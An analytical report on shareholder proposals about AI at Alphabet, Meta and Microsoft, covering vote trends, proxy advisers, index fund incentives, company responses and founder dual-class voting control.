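Glass Lewis calculate that AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta won an average of 21.4% of the vote in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages exaggerate the recent change because the proposals differ from year to year. The 2026 figure probably covers the eight proposals at Alphabet and Meta and the two at Amazon for which Glass Lewis give results, since those ten also average 7.6%. The water proposal and a request that Amazon set up an AI advisory council focused on workers (0.001%) won almost no support. Without those two, the average would be 9.3%, close to the 2025 figure.

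If a proposal gets only 0.001% of the vote, the filer probably raised it at the meeting itself, without a place in the company's proxy statement. In 2025 a shareholder did this at Alphabet with a proposal about preloading AI apps on Android phones. According to Alphabet, it received 342 votes for and 12.5 billion against. If the SEC abolishes Rule 14a-8, results like that may become common for small shareholders.

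Comparing votes on the same request at the same company shows the trend better. Shareholders have voted at least twice on nine of the requests discussed here, including the one on Amazon's emissions, and eight have lost support. Most lost only a point or two. But support for the misinformation proposal at Alphabet fell by almost half, from 17.6% in 2024 to 9.3% in 2026, and support for the NLPC's data proposal at Microsoft fell from 36.2% to 13.4% in one year. Only the data proposal at Meta gained support, by a fraction of a point.

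The collapse in support at Microsoft is hard to explain. The request did not change, as PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* shows, yet it lost about 1.1 billion votes, equal to 15% of the company's shares. A general loss of interest in AI proposals cannot be the whole reason. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that the same request won 37.6% of the votes outside the founder-held share class that year, and corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* reports that it won 32.9% of outside votes at Meta, also in 2026. Some large investors may have decided that Microsoft now disclosed enough, or an influential proxy adviser may have changed its recommendation for Microsoft.

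The data proposal has now fallen short of the 15% needed on a second attempt at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. So have the proposals on oil and gas at Microsoft and on misinformation and targeted advertising at Alphabet. Under the current rule, the lower votes could let these companies keep most of the main AI requests of the past three years off their ballots for a while. The human rights proposal at Microsoft will be subject to the 15% threshold for the first time on December 8.

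### What the proxy advisers recommend

Large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year, most of them within a few months, and many pay a proxy adviser to read the proposals. The two main advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, usually ask whether the risk raised in a proposal matters to the company's finances, whether the company already discloses enough about it and whether the request leaves the board some discretion. Some clients follow the advice automatically. Others use it as one input or have the adviser apply their own voting policy.

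The proxy adviser ISS supported the human rights proposal at Microsoft in 2025, while another adviser, Glass Lewis, opposed it. GeekWire called ISS's support rare for a first attempt. The proposal won 26.3% of the vote, so it did not need Glass Lewis's support to do well.

Glass Lewis' support is not enough on its own to win a proposal a large share of the vote. Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025) recommended voting for both the data and the deepfake proposals at Meta, but the deepfake proposal won only about a fifth of the votes even among outside shareholders. At Microsoft, Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2024) supported the proposals on training data, misinformation and military weapons, which won 36.2%, 18.7% and 15.3%. It opposed one about data centres in countries with poor human rights records, which won 32.0%.

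ISS has more clients and probably influences more votes. *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen, 2016) compared companies just above and just below a cutoff that ISS used to decide how closely to examine executive pay, and found that a negative recommendation reduced support in the pay vote by about 25 percentage points. That is good evidence that the advice itself affects votes, though investors may rely on it less for a contentious AI proposal than for a routine pay vote.

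Proxy advisers are also losing influence. Republican politicians accuse them of pushing political causes, and some large investors now do the advisers' work in-house. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing house voting recommendations in 2027 and instead help clients apply their own policies. Filers could then no longer win over many investors by persuading one firm.

### Why index managers seldom vote against the board

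The three largest index fund managers, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street, held 9.1%, 7.5% and 3.9% of Microsoft in late 2024, according to Glass Lewis. Each has its own team that decides how to vote, rather than leaving the decision to proxy advisers. The teams say they support a proposal only if it serves clients' financial interests, concerns a serious risk that the company has not dealt with, and does not interfere with how management runs the business. Some clients can now choose a voting policy, but the managers still decide most of the votes.

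These teams now support far fewer environmental and social proposals, the category that includes most AI proposals. BlackRock reported supporting 47% of such proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. Vanguard reported supporting none of the roughly 400 it considered in the United States in the 2024 season. The managers say many recent proposals have been too prescriptive or have asked for information that companies already publish. They also had a commercial reason to become more cautious, because over the same years Republican state officials withdrew money from BlackRock over its stance on climate change.

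In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor with more than 5% of a company may have to make much fuller disclosures if it pressures management, even in private, for example by making its vote for directors depend on a change of policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. They could still vote for an AI proposal, but the guidance discouraged them from backing that vote with a threat to vote against directors, which might make a board take the proposal seriously.

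Politics may be worsening a deeper problem that Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst describe in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). They argue that index managers have little financial reason to oversee companies closely, even when doing so would benefit their clients. The manager pays for the oversight, but almost all of the gain goes to its clients. If better oversight raised Microsoft's value by 1%, or about $33 billion at its size in 2024, Vanguard's clients would gain about $3 billion. If Vanguard charged them 0.05% a year, its revenue would rise by $1.5 million a year. Competing funds that track the same index would gain just as much, so Vanguard could not use the result to attract customers.

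Bebchuk and Hirst also argue that managers have reasons to avoid offending companies, which choose the funds for their employees' pension plans, and politicians, who could restrict the managers' power. They found that the three managers spent a tiny fraction of their fee income on overseeing companies and avoided filing shareholder proposals. The managers' defenders reply that very large managers can spread the cost of research over many companies and need a reputation for responsible voting to win clients. Both points help explain why the managers have voting teams, but they are less convincing as reasons to study a difficult AI proposal closely, since accepting the board's view saves time and trouble.

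### The universal-owner argument

Index funds might still seem to be natural supporters of AI safety because they own shares in so many companies. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea of the "universal owner", an investor with a stake in nearly the whole economy. Such an investor should want each company to avoid harming the others, even if that reduces the company's profits.

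Suppose an investor owns 1% of every listed company, including an AI developer. The developer could add $50 billion to its own value by releasing a model early, but the release would carry a 1% chance of an accident that takes $10 trillion off the value of all the other companies. The investor would gain $500 million from the early release but lose an average of $1 billion from the risk of an accident, so it should want the developer to wait. Someone who owned 1% of only the developer would want the early release, at least if the accident didn't reduce the developer's own value.

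The argument applies especially well to competition between developers. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street are among the largest holders of both Microsoft and Meta, according to Glass Lewis and the firm's Microsoft paper from the previous year. If Microsoft merely takes customers from Meta, an investor in both gains little, so it has much less reason than either company's chief executive to accept extra danger to win.

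But a universal owner's broad holdings also give it a reason to favour speed. If AI makes banks, factories and hospitals more productive, the owner's other holdings rise in value, and a delay postpones those gains. The argument therefore supports caution only if the expected damage outweighs the gains, which is what people who disagree about AI risk dispute. The value of a share portfolio is also a poor measure of catastrophe. An investor can lose no more than everything it owns, so in purely financial terms human extinction is no worse than the collapse of every company, and the deaths of people who own no shares do not count.

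Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) makes a related objection about climate change. Much of the damage would fall on people and businesses outside the portfolios of American index funds, so the funds' financial interest in preventing it is smaller than the total harm. Tallarita adds that a manager runs many funds with different holdings and owes a duty to the investors in each. If Vanguard pushed Microsoft to give up profits to benefit the wider market, investors in a Vanguard fund that held only technology companies could fairly complain.

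A manager that asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to delay their models at the same time would also risk a lawsuit. In 2024 Texas and other states sued the three managers, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The managers denied it.

Large pension and sovereign wealth funds fit the universal-owner argument better, because they invest for decades and keep the gains from their own votes. But they hold few of the shares. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, was the only government fund among Microsoft's 20 largest holders in late 2024, with 1.3%.

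## What the companies changed in response

No AI proposal at Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta has won a majority, but a board can oppose a proposal and still adopt part of it months later. Shareholders who file proposals tend to take credit for such changes. It is hard to tell how much influence they had, because companies rarely explain the changes and are usually also under pressure from reporters, regulators and their own staff.

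A claim that shareholders caused a change is more convincing if the change came soon after their request and the company itself gives that reason. Neither is enough alone, because a change may follow a proposal for other reasons, and a company may credit shareholders to flatter them or avoid crediting them so as not to encourage more proposals. The claim is weaker if a law, a court case, a newspaper investigation or a staff protest would explain the change just as well. The kind of change also matters, because a new report may help investors but affects the public only if the company then builds, sells or refuses something it otherwise would not have.

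### Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee

In opposing SHARE's proposal in 2026, Alphabet cited its risk committee, three directors who help the board oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the proposal as the only one that year that may have influenced the company, because the board had acted before the vote.

Court records show that the committee came from a separate lawsuit over competition law. In 2021 pension funds from Detroit and Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had let Google break competition law in search, advertising and its app store. Alphabet agreed in the settlement to create the committee and spend at least $500 million on compliance over ten years, according to the *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025) by the funds' lawyers, Scott+Scott.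 On July 1, 2025, Alphabet told the court in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the committee did not exist yet. The board adopted the committee's charter on October 22, the day the judge entered final judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). SHARE's proposal must have come later, since it responds to the charters the board adopted that month.

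Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, told the judge that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that the two sides had fought over it harder than over the money, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Feldman had a reason to credit the lawsuit, because Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether the settlement gave shareholders anything of value. But his account fits the dates, and Lin saw real value in the committee, though she doubted much of the rest of the settlement. She thought government investigations had probably caused the company's other compliance reforms. Feldman objected that if plaintiffs got no credit for reforms made during a case, they would tell companies to delay them until after a settlement.

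Lin also questioned how much the $500 million added. Feldman reported that Alphabet had spent $78 million in 2024 on one programme to centralise compliance, while the settlement works out at $50 million a year if spread over ten years. Feldman said the two figures cover different things and expected Alphabet to spend the money much sooner.

An older proposal has a better claim to credit than SHARE's. *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023) listed AI among the subjects that might be too much for Alphabet's audit committee. Shareholders rejected it, with 8.4% of the vote in favor, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of mostly religious investors. Two years later the board created something close to what the filers wanted. The filers may have helped spread the idea, but the lawsuit was already under way when they filed, and the parties to it had held their first mediation in December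 2022.

The committee has given shareholders little of the AI oversight they asked for. Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter does not mention AI. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) points out that, in the same reorganisation, the board removed oversight of civil and human rights from the audit committee's charter, where it had been since 2020. Alphabet replies that the whole board regularly discusses AI strategy, that the new committee covers AI risks "as needed", and that broad charters keep committees flexible. Microsoft and Meta both name AI in a committee's charter, so Alphabet's directors could easily have done the same.

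Alphabet's AI policy has moved away from what some filers wanted. In June 2024 the company's shareholders rejected *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), a proposal from the Investor Alliance for Human Rights to make the audit committee responsible for the company's AI activities. Eight months later Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. SHARE complained that shareholders could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

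### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft did much more than publish a report when it restricted the Israeli military's use of its services, but shareholders were only one of several groups pressing for this. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance (AP story in Fortune). Employees were already protesting. In May Microsoft (2025) responded to concerns from "our employees and the public", saying that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It also admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or on government clouds run by other suppliers.

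Investors filed their proposal on customer misuse on July 1, according to *Risky Business* (2025), their briefing for other shareholders. Microsoft announced no change over the next five weeks. On August 6, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had switched off certain storage and AI services.

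*The Guardian*'s reporting was almost certainly the immediate cause. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the newspaper and explained that its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The memo doesn't mention shareholders.

The influence of the staff is harder to isolate. Their protests and the AP's reporting had led to a review that found nothing wrong, so they were not enough on their own to end the services. But Smith addressed the memo to employees and acknowledged that many of them cared about the issue. The evidence that investors influenced the decision is weaker. Their proposal came before it, but Microsoft had taken no visible action on the proposal until the story broke. Still, the board knew that autumn that it would soon have to defend itself at a shareholder meeting, which may have made delay less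 attractive.

Shareholders more plausibly influenced what followed. In June 2026, six months after the proposal won 26% of the vote, Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which lists shareholders among those who had raised concerns. The company promised to improve its checks before signing national security contracts, which is close to what the filers cared about. It also promised regular reviews of its acceptable use policies and more guidance for employees, who had had a new channel for reporting concerns anonymously since the previous autumn. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures*, highlight changes to the company's oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Microsoft attributes the measures to Covington's suggestions and its own ideas, so the vote was at most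 one cause among several.

Investor Advocates for Social Justice object that the summary sets no deadlines, barely explains how Covington investigated, and does not settle whether the military used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza. The restrictions were also narrow. Microsoft kept working for the defence ministry, and the investors count at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Microsoft cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud, so the surveillance may well have continued after Microsoft stopped providing a service.

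### Deals to withdraw a proposal

The clearest evidence of shareholder influence comes from proposals that never reached a vote. In June 2021 investors asked Microsoft for an independent review of how its products might harm human rights, according to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*. By October the company had agreed to a review covering its work for police, immigration authorities and other government bodies. It said it was acting "in response to shareholder requests", and the investors withdrew the proposal, as reported in Fortune's *Microsoft to commission human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021). Employees had raised similar concerns, according to GeekWire, but the timing and Microsoft's own explanation suggest that shareholders prompted the review.

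The review promised in the deal came out in 2023, a year late, and did not settle the underlying problem. One of the investors behind the deal, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, is now the lead filer of the proposal for Microsoft to explain how well it checks its customers.

Microsoft has made other similar deals. In 2022 the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked whether its lobbying matched its stated principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. They withdrew the proposal when Microsoft promised to disclose more about its political activity, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). In 2025 a conservative group of investors dropped a proposal about discounts for nonprofits after Microsoft clarified that recipients did not have to attest to nondiscrimination, as NDTV's *Microsoft, facing conservative pressure,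 disavows religion bias* reports. The agreement on proposal rights that Holloway described came about in much the same way. In each case Microsoft agreed to review, disclose or clarify something, or to leave an existing right alone, and did not have to give up a customer or hold back a product.

No comparable deal over AI has become public at Alphabet or Meta. In 2023 neither Alphabet nor Amazon contacted the filers of any proposal that Open MIC supported, according to Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023). Founder control gives Alphabet and Meta less reason to bargain, but it does not fully explain the difference. When Microsoft agreed to its human rights review in 2021, similar requests had failed at Apple and Amazon as well, and neither has a shareholder with a majority of the votes. Some companies may be more willing to negotiate, and some may make deals that nobody announces.

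Companies have also published AI policies soon after a shareholder vote without making a deal with investors, but the vote did not necessarily prompt them to publish. Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024, five months after shareholders voted on Arjuna Capital's misinformation proposal. But in July 2023 it had already promised the White House an annual report on how it governs AI.

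Apple is a similar case. In February 2024, a request for a report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, according to Sustainable Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"*. That June, Apple published four short principles for responsible AI on the day it announced Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The launch explains the principles at least as well as the vote does. The principles also fell well short of the report the filers had requested.

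The Meta committee charter that SHARE cites as an example of good AI oversight is dated May 30, 2024, the day after Meta's shareholders voted on Arjuna's proposal. But boards often revise their charters around the annual meeting, and Arjuna had asked for a report on misinformation rather than a change to the charter.

### What research on other companies has found

In *Active Ownership* (2015), Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li analysed 2,152 attempts by one large asset manager to change how 613 American companies handled environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. By the manager's own count, 18% succeeded. Companies were more likely to agree if they had a reputation to protect and the means to make the change. On environmental and social issues, investors did better when they worked together. Shares in the companies that agreed did about 7% better than expected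 over the following year, but there was no such gain after failed attempts.

In *Shareholder Engagement on Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance* (2022), Tamas Barko, Martijn Cremers and Luc Renneboog studied more than 800 engagements by another investor and found that about 60% succeeded. The gap probably comes more from which companies each investor approached and what it counted as success than from how persuasive it was.

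Both rates also include companies that would have changed anyway. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel, 2024) addressed this problem with a randomised experiment. An index provider wrote to 300 companies, chosen at random from 1,227, and urged them to commit to a science-based climate target so that they could stay in its climate indices. A year later, 21.0% of them had committed, compared with 15.7% of the companies that got no letter. The letter worked, but an investor counting successes would have claimed 63 companies, about 47 of which would probably have committed without it.

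The evidence on defeated proposals is mixed. *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (2016), by Jody Grewal, George Serafeim and Aaron Yoon, examined 2,665 proposals and found that companies' ratings on the issue in question improved afterwards, although almost none of the proposals had won a majority. Parthiban David, Matt Bloom and Amy Hillman studied large American companies in the 1990s for *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (2007). They found that managers settled more readily with powerful shareholders, but that companies' social performance got worse after proposals. They suggest that managers may have spent money on resisting critics instead of fixing the problem. In both studies, filers did not choose companies at random, and the companies they targeted may already have been about to improve or get worse.

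Majority votes have a clearer effect. In *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (2010), Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben studied governance proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004. Boards became much more likely to carry out these proposals over the period, especially when the vote was large or the filer influential. Directors who did so were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. This gives people who file AI proposals little reason for optimism, because their proposals have not come close to a majority at these companies. The investment firm Engine No. 1 carried out a threat to replace directors at ExxonMobil in 2021, but the same threat would not be credible at Alphabet or Meta.

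Investors' requests are most likely to succeed when they cost the company little. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan found in *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (2021) that environmental proposals led large American companies to disclose more about climate risk. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (2020), a research review by Kölbel, Heeb and two colleagues, concludes that engagement is less likely to succeed when the request is more expensive. Microsoft's deals fit this pattern. A request to delay a frontier model would be very expensive, because the company might lose months of revenue and fall behind its competitors.

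### Whether shareholders have held back a model

There is no public evidence that a frontier AI developer has delayed, limited or cancelled a model because shareholders asked. Shareholders did not request this in their proposals at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, so the absence of such a change is weak evidence of how a company would respond if they did.

Google has withdrawn AI products under other kinds of pressure. In February 2024 it switched off Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after the model produced historically inaccurate ones, including Black Nazis. In the autumn of 2025 it removed the Gemma model from AI Studio, its website for developers, after a US senator said the model had generated false criminal allegations about her. Google acted within days both times, whereas a shareholder seeking either change would have had to wait months for a vote.

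The nearest precedent for a campaign to restrict a model is the one against Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal to stop selling it to governments unless an independent review cleared it. In June 2020, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd and protests spread across the United States, Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition for a year. It said this might give Congress time to write rules, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. The shareholders who filed the proposal had helped keep the issue in front of the board, but it took the protests to get a ban.

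## Founder voting control at Alphabet and Meta

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders approved every item the board supported and rejected all ten shareholder proposals. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes, so the outcome was settled in advance, as it is at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority. The official results at both companies are therefore a poor guide to what other shareholders want, but a short calculation recovers most of that information.

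### Alphabet's three share classes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. The Class B shares belong mostly to the founders and do not trade. Before the June meeting, there were 5,824 million Class A shares, 836 million Class B and 5,456 million Class C, so Class B made up 6.9% of the shares and 58.9% of the votes. Page had 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

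Class C shares help the founders keep their voting majority. Alphabet pays its staff in these shares, which dilutes the founders' claim on profits but not their voting power. Even a very large sale of new shares hardly changes the balance of votes. Two days before the meeting, Alphabet (2026) priced an $84.75 billion offering to pay for AI computing. The share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) imply that Class B still carried 58.7% of the votes in mid-July, though the company may not have issued all the new shares by then.

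### Estimating outside support

Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so anyone who wants to know how outside shareholders voted has to estimate it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that the holders of Class B cast all their votes against every shareholder proposal, as the board recommended, and takes those votes out of the count. If F is the number of votes for a proposal, T the number cast (including abstentions) and B the number of Class B votes, then:

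outside support ≈ F / (T − B)

In June, Class B shares accounted for 8,358 million of the 12,370 million total votes, which leaves 4,012 million. The NLPC's proposal on AI training data won 1,511 million votes, or 12.2% of the total but about 38% of the votes outside Class B. The equal-voting proposal, which asked the board for a plan to give every share one vote, preferably within seven years, won 3,847 million votes, or 31.1% of the total but about 96% of the votes outside Class B.

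If every outside shareholder had backed the same proposal, it would have received only 4,012 million of 12,370 million votes, or 32%. A 31% result at Alphabet is therefore almost the maximum, whereas at Microsoft it would mean that most shareholders disagreed.

If the estimate is wrong, it overstates support among Class A holders. If some Class B holders did not vote, T − B is too small, and if some voted for the proposal, F is too large. This could happen at Alphabet because directors and executives own only 92.2% of Class B. The company does not disclose how the other Class B holders, who have about 654 million votes, cast them. Treating those holders as outside shareholders, and removing only the votes of directors and executives, puts support at about 82% for equal voting and 32% for the AI data proposal. The filers' claim that 98% of outside votes backed equal voting in 2025 is probably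 also too high, because it was calculated by removing all Class B votes.

Holders of nearly a third of Class A shares did not vote on the proposals. But votes in favor of equal voting came to about two-thirds of the total number of Class A shares. Even if those votes included all 654 million uncertain votes, holders of more than half of Class A shares backed the proposal.

### The same calculation at Meta

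Meta's structure is simpler than Alphabet's, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share. Zuckerberg holds 60.8% of the votes because he owns 99.8% of Class B, according to Meta's 2026 proxy statement. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the number of Class B shares present at the May meeting. Those shares carried 3,423 million of the 4,969 million votes cast, so outside shareholders could have cast at most 31%.

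The equal-voting proposal won 1,313 million votes, 26.5% of the votes for and against but about 85% of outside votes. Zuckerberg's block was more than twice as large as the entire vote in favour, so he cannot have cast all of it for the proposal. Estimates of outside support in 2024 and 2025 are similarly high. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives the filers' estimate of 88% for 2025, while Illinois State Treasurer Michael Frerichs (2026) estimated 82.4% for 2025 and 83.8% for 2024.

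The table counts abstentions as votes cast, so a few results are a tenth of a point lower than they would be if only votes for and against were counted. The last column estimates the results if each Class B share had carried one vote and its owner had still voted against. The Alphabet figures exclude Class C shares, whose holders have no voting record.

| Request (2026) | Votes for (millions) | Official support | Outside support | Support if Class B had one vote per share |
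|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: equal voting | 3,847 | 31.1% | 96% | 79% |
| Alphabet: report on AI training data | 1,511 | 12.2% | 38% | 31% |
| Alphabet: report on AI misinformation | 1,146 | 9.3% | 29% | 24% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight by the audit committee | 461 | 3.7% | 11% | 10% |
| Meta: equal voting | 1,313 | 26.4% | 85% | 70% |
| Meta: report votes by share class | 999 | 20.1% | 65% | 53% |
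| Meta: report on AI training data | 504 | 10.1% | 33% | 27% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 328 | 6.6% | 21% | 17% |

The last two columns differ because the founders would remain very large shareholders under equal voting. Alphabet's advisory vote on executive pay won an estimated 40.7% support outside Class B, but it would have passed with about 51% if each Class B share had carried one vote, cast in favour. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes instead that one vote per share would have reversed the result.

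Founder votes may have defeated three AI proposals in 2024. Frerichs estimates that 53.4% of outside votes at Meta backed the proposal for a report on AI misinformation, slightly below Open MIC's figure. At Alphabet, two AI proposals won 17.6% and 18.6% of all votes that year. If turnout was similar to 2026's, that was between 47% and 57% of outside votes, depending on how one treats the uncertain Class B shares. If the founders' shares had carried one vote each, all three proposals would probably have won only about 45%. In 2026, no AI proposal at either company came close to half of the outside vote.

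Founder control had a clearer effect on director elections. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 82.7% of the vote for a seat on Meta's board in 2026 but only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes, according to corpgov. Meta disclosed that Elkann had attended "at least 70%" of the previous year's board and committee meetings; the usual standard is 75%. Alphabet's board chair, John Hennessy, won an estimated 53.8% of the vote excluding Class B shares.

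### Whether founder control could protect safety

Alphabet's board defends its share structure by saying it "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets managers take large, calculated risks, with AI as the leading example. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani give the theory behind this argument in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). A founder may see value in a project that outsiders cannot verify, and control gives the founder time to pursue it. Without control, outsiders may remove the founder before the project has had time to succeed, and a founder who expects this will not start it.

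The same argument applies to safety. Suppose a developer's chief executive wants to delay a model for six months because internal tests look worrying. Shareholders would see the lost revenue at once, but they would not see the accident that the delay prevented. The chief executive of a company with dispersed owners might lose the job over the delay, but Zuckerberg would not. He would also bear only about 14% of the financial loss, because that is his share of Meta's economic interest. If the delay took $10 billion off the company's value, he would lose about $1.4 billion.

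If a founder rushes out a dangerous model to win a race, or for the prestige of winning it, other shareholders also bear 86% of any loss in value. Founder control makes the company's conduct depend more on what the founder wants, so it improves safety only if the founder wants safety more than the other shareholders do.

The founders' known conduct gives little reason to assume that they would use their voting control to slow AI development. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but kept it from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. When ChatGPT appeared, Page and Brin had enough votes to let Google keep waiting. Instead they met executives and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search, as Nico Grant reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (2023). In a 2025 memo, Brin recommended a 60-hour week to staff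 working on the Gemini models and said the final race to human-level AI was under way.

At Meta, outside investors have asked for restraint, though for financial reasons. Shareholders who filed the equal-voting proposal point to a $214 billion fall in Meta's market value in October 2025, when investors worried about its AI spending. A month earlier, Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. If its board had answered to those investors, Meta might well have built more slowly. In this case, the "short-term pressure" that founder control protects the company from would have favoured caution.

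A founder could still use voting control for safety later, for example after a serious accident or on evidence that outsiders have not seen. Critics' main complaint is that a company relying on this has no remedy if the founder judges badly. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that even a founder who was the best leader when the company listed may not be decades later. The founder can also sell down to a small economic stake while keeping control, which weakens the incentive to run the company well over time.

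The Meta filers blame one-person control for a series of failures, including privacy fines and what Meta's own Oversight Board called a hasty rollback of content rules. But regulators have also fined companies without a controlling founder, and the filers offer no comparison to show that Meta did worse because of its share structure.

The complaint about one person's judgement fits Meta better than Alphabet, where neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone. If Brin sided with all the outside shareholders against Page, they would have about 60% of the votes cast. A disagreement between the founders over AI safety would therefore give outside shareholders real influence, although there is no public sign of such a disagreement.

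### How dual-class companies have done over time

Research on dual-class companies deals mostly with their value to investors. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American dual-class companies between 1995 and 2002. They found that companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on the profits, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie investigated why in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). They found that as the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake widened, chief executives received more pay and were more likely to make acquisitions that reduced shareholder value.

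Some evidence also supports dual-class shares. *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (2016), by Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu, found that dual-class companies attracted fewer short-term investors, spent more on research and grew faster. These companies chose their own structure, so their founders may have had better prospects to begin with.

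Company age partly reconciles these results. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. The dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years on average. This suggests founder control is most useful early on. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both are well past that period.

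Averages can mislead about a single company, and Alphabet's returns do not fit the critics' argument well. Its shareholders earned 204% in the three years to the end of 2025, a higher return than at more than 90% of companies in the S&P 100. But a high share price is not evidence of safety. None of these studies tests whether founder-controlled companies cause fewer accidents or hold back dangerous products, and the safety argument for founder control would need that evidence.

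### Attempts to limit founder control

The remedy with the best support in the research is an expiry date, after which every share carries one vote. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large owners, recommends seven years. Groupon, the online discount company, listed in 2011 with a five-year limit, and its two share classes merged in 2016. But a founder has to accept the limit before listing, when investors can still refuse to buy, because changing the charter afterwards requires the founder's votes. To avoid relying on founders' consent, the Council asked the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq in 2018 to require expiry dates from newly listed companies, but neither adopted the rule.

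Index providers briefly put stronger pressure on companies with unequal voting rights. After the social media company Snap sold shares with no voting rights in 2017, S&P Dow Jones barred companies with multiple share classes from joining the S&P 500. Exclusion penalizes a company because index funds must buy the shares of any company that joins. But the ban exempted existing members, including Alphabet and Facebook (now Meta), and S&P lifted it in 2023. Another provider, FTSE Russell, still generally requires public shareholders to hold more than 5% of the votes, which Alphabet and Meta easily satisfy.

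Shareholders have been more successful at stopping founder control from growing. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth and keep his voting majority. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before he was due to testify. As a result, Zuckerberg still loses voting power when he sells or gives away shares, whereas Page and Brin can sell their non-voting Class C shares without losing any.

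The most modest remedy is for companies to report votes by share class. Frerichs, who filed this request at Meta, notes that the clothing company Duluth Trading and the broadcaster Salem Media already do so, and that Nike does so for director elections. The Council of Institutional Investors added the practice to its guidelines, calling the current system "a guessing game". The request won 17.1% of the vote at Meta on an earlier attempt, according to PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, and 20.1% in 2026. Glass Lewis describes the 2026 result as near-majority support after adjusting for unequal votes, but by Meta's own counts it was around 65% of outside votes.

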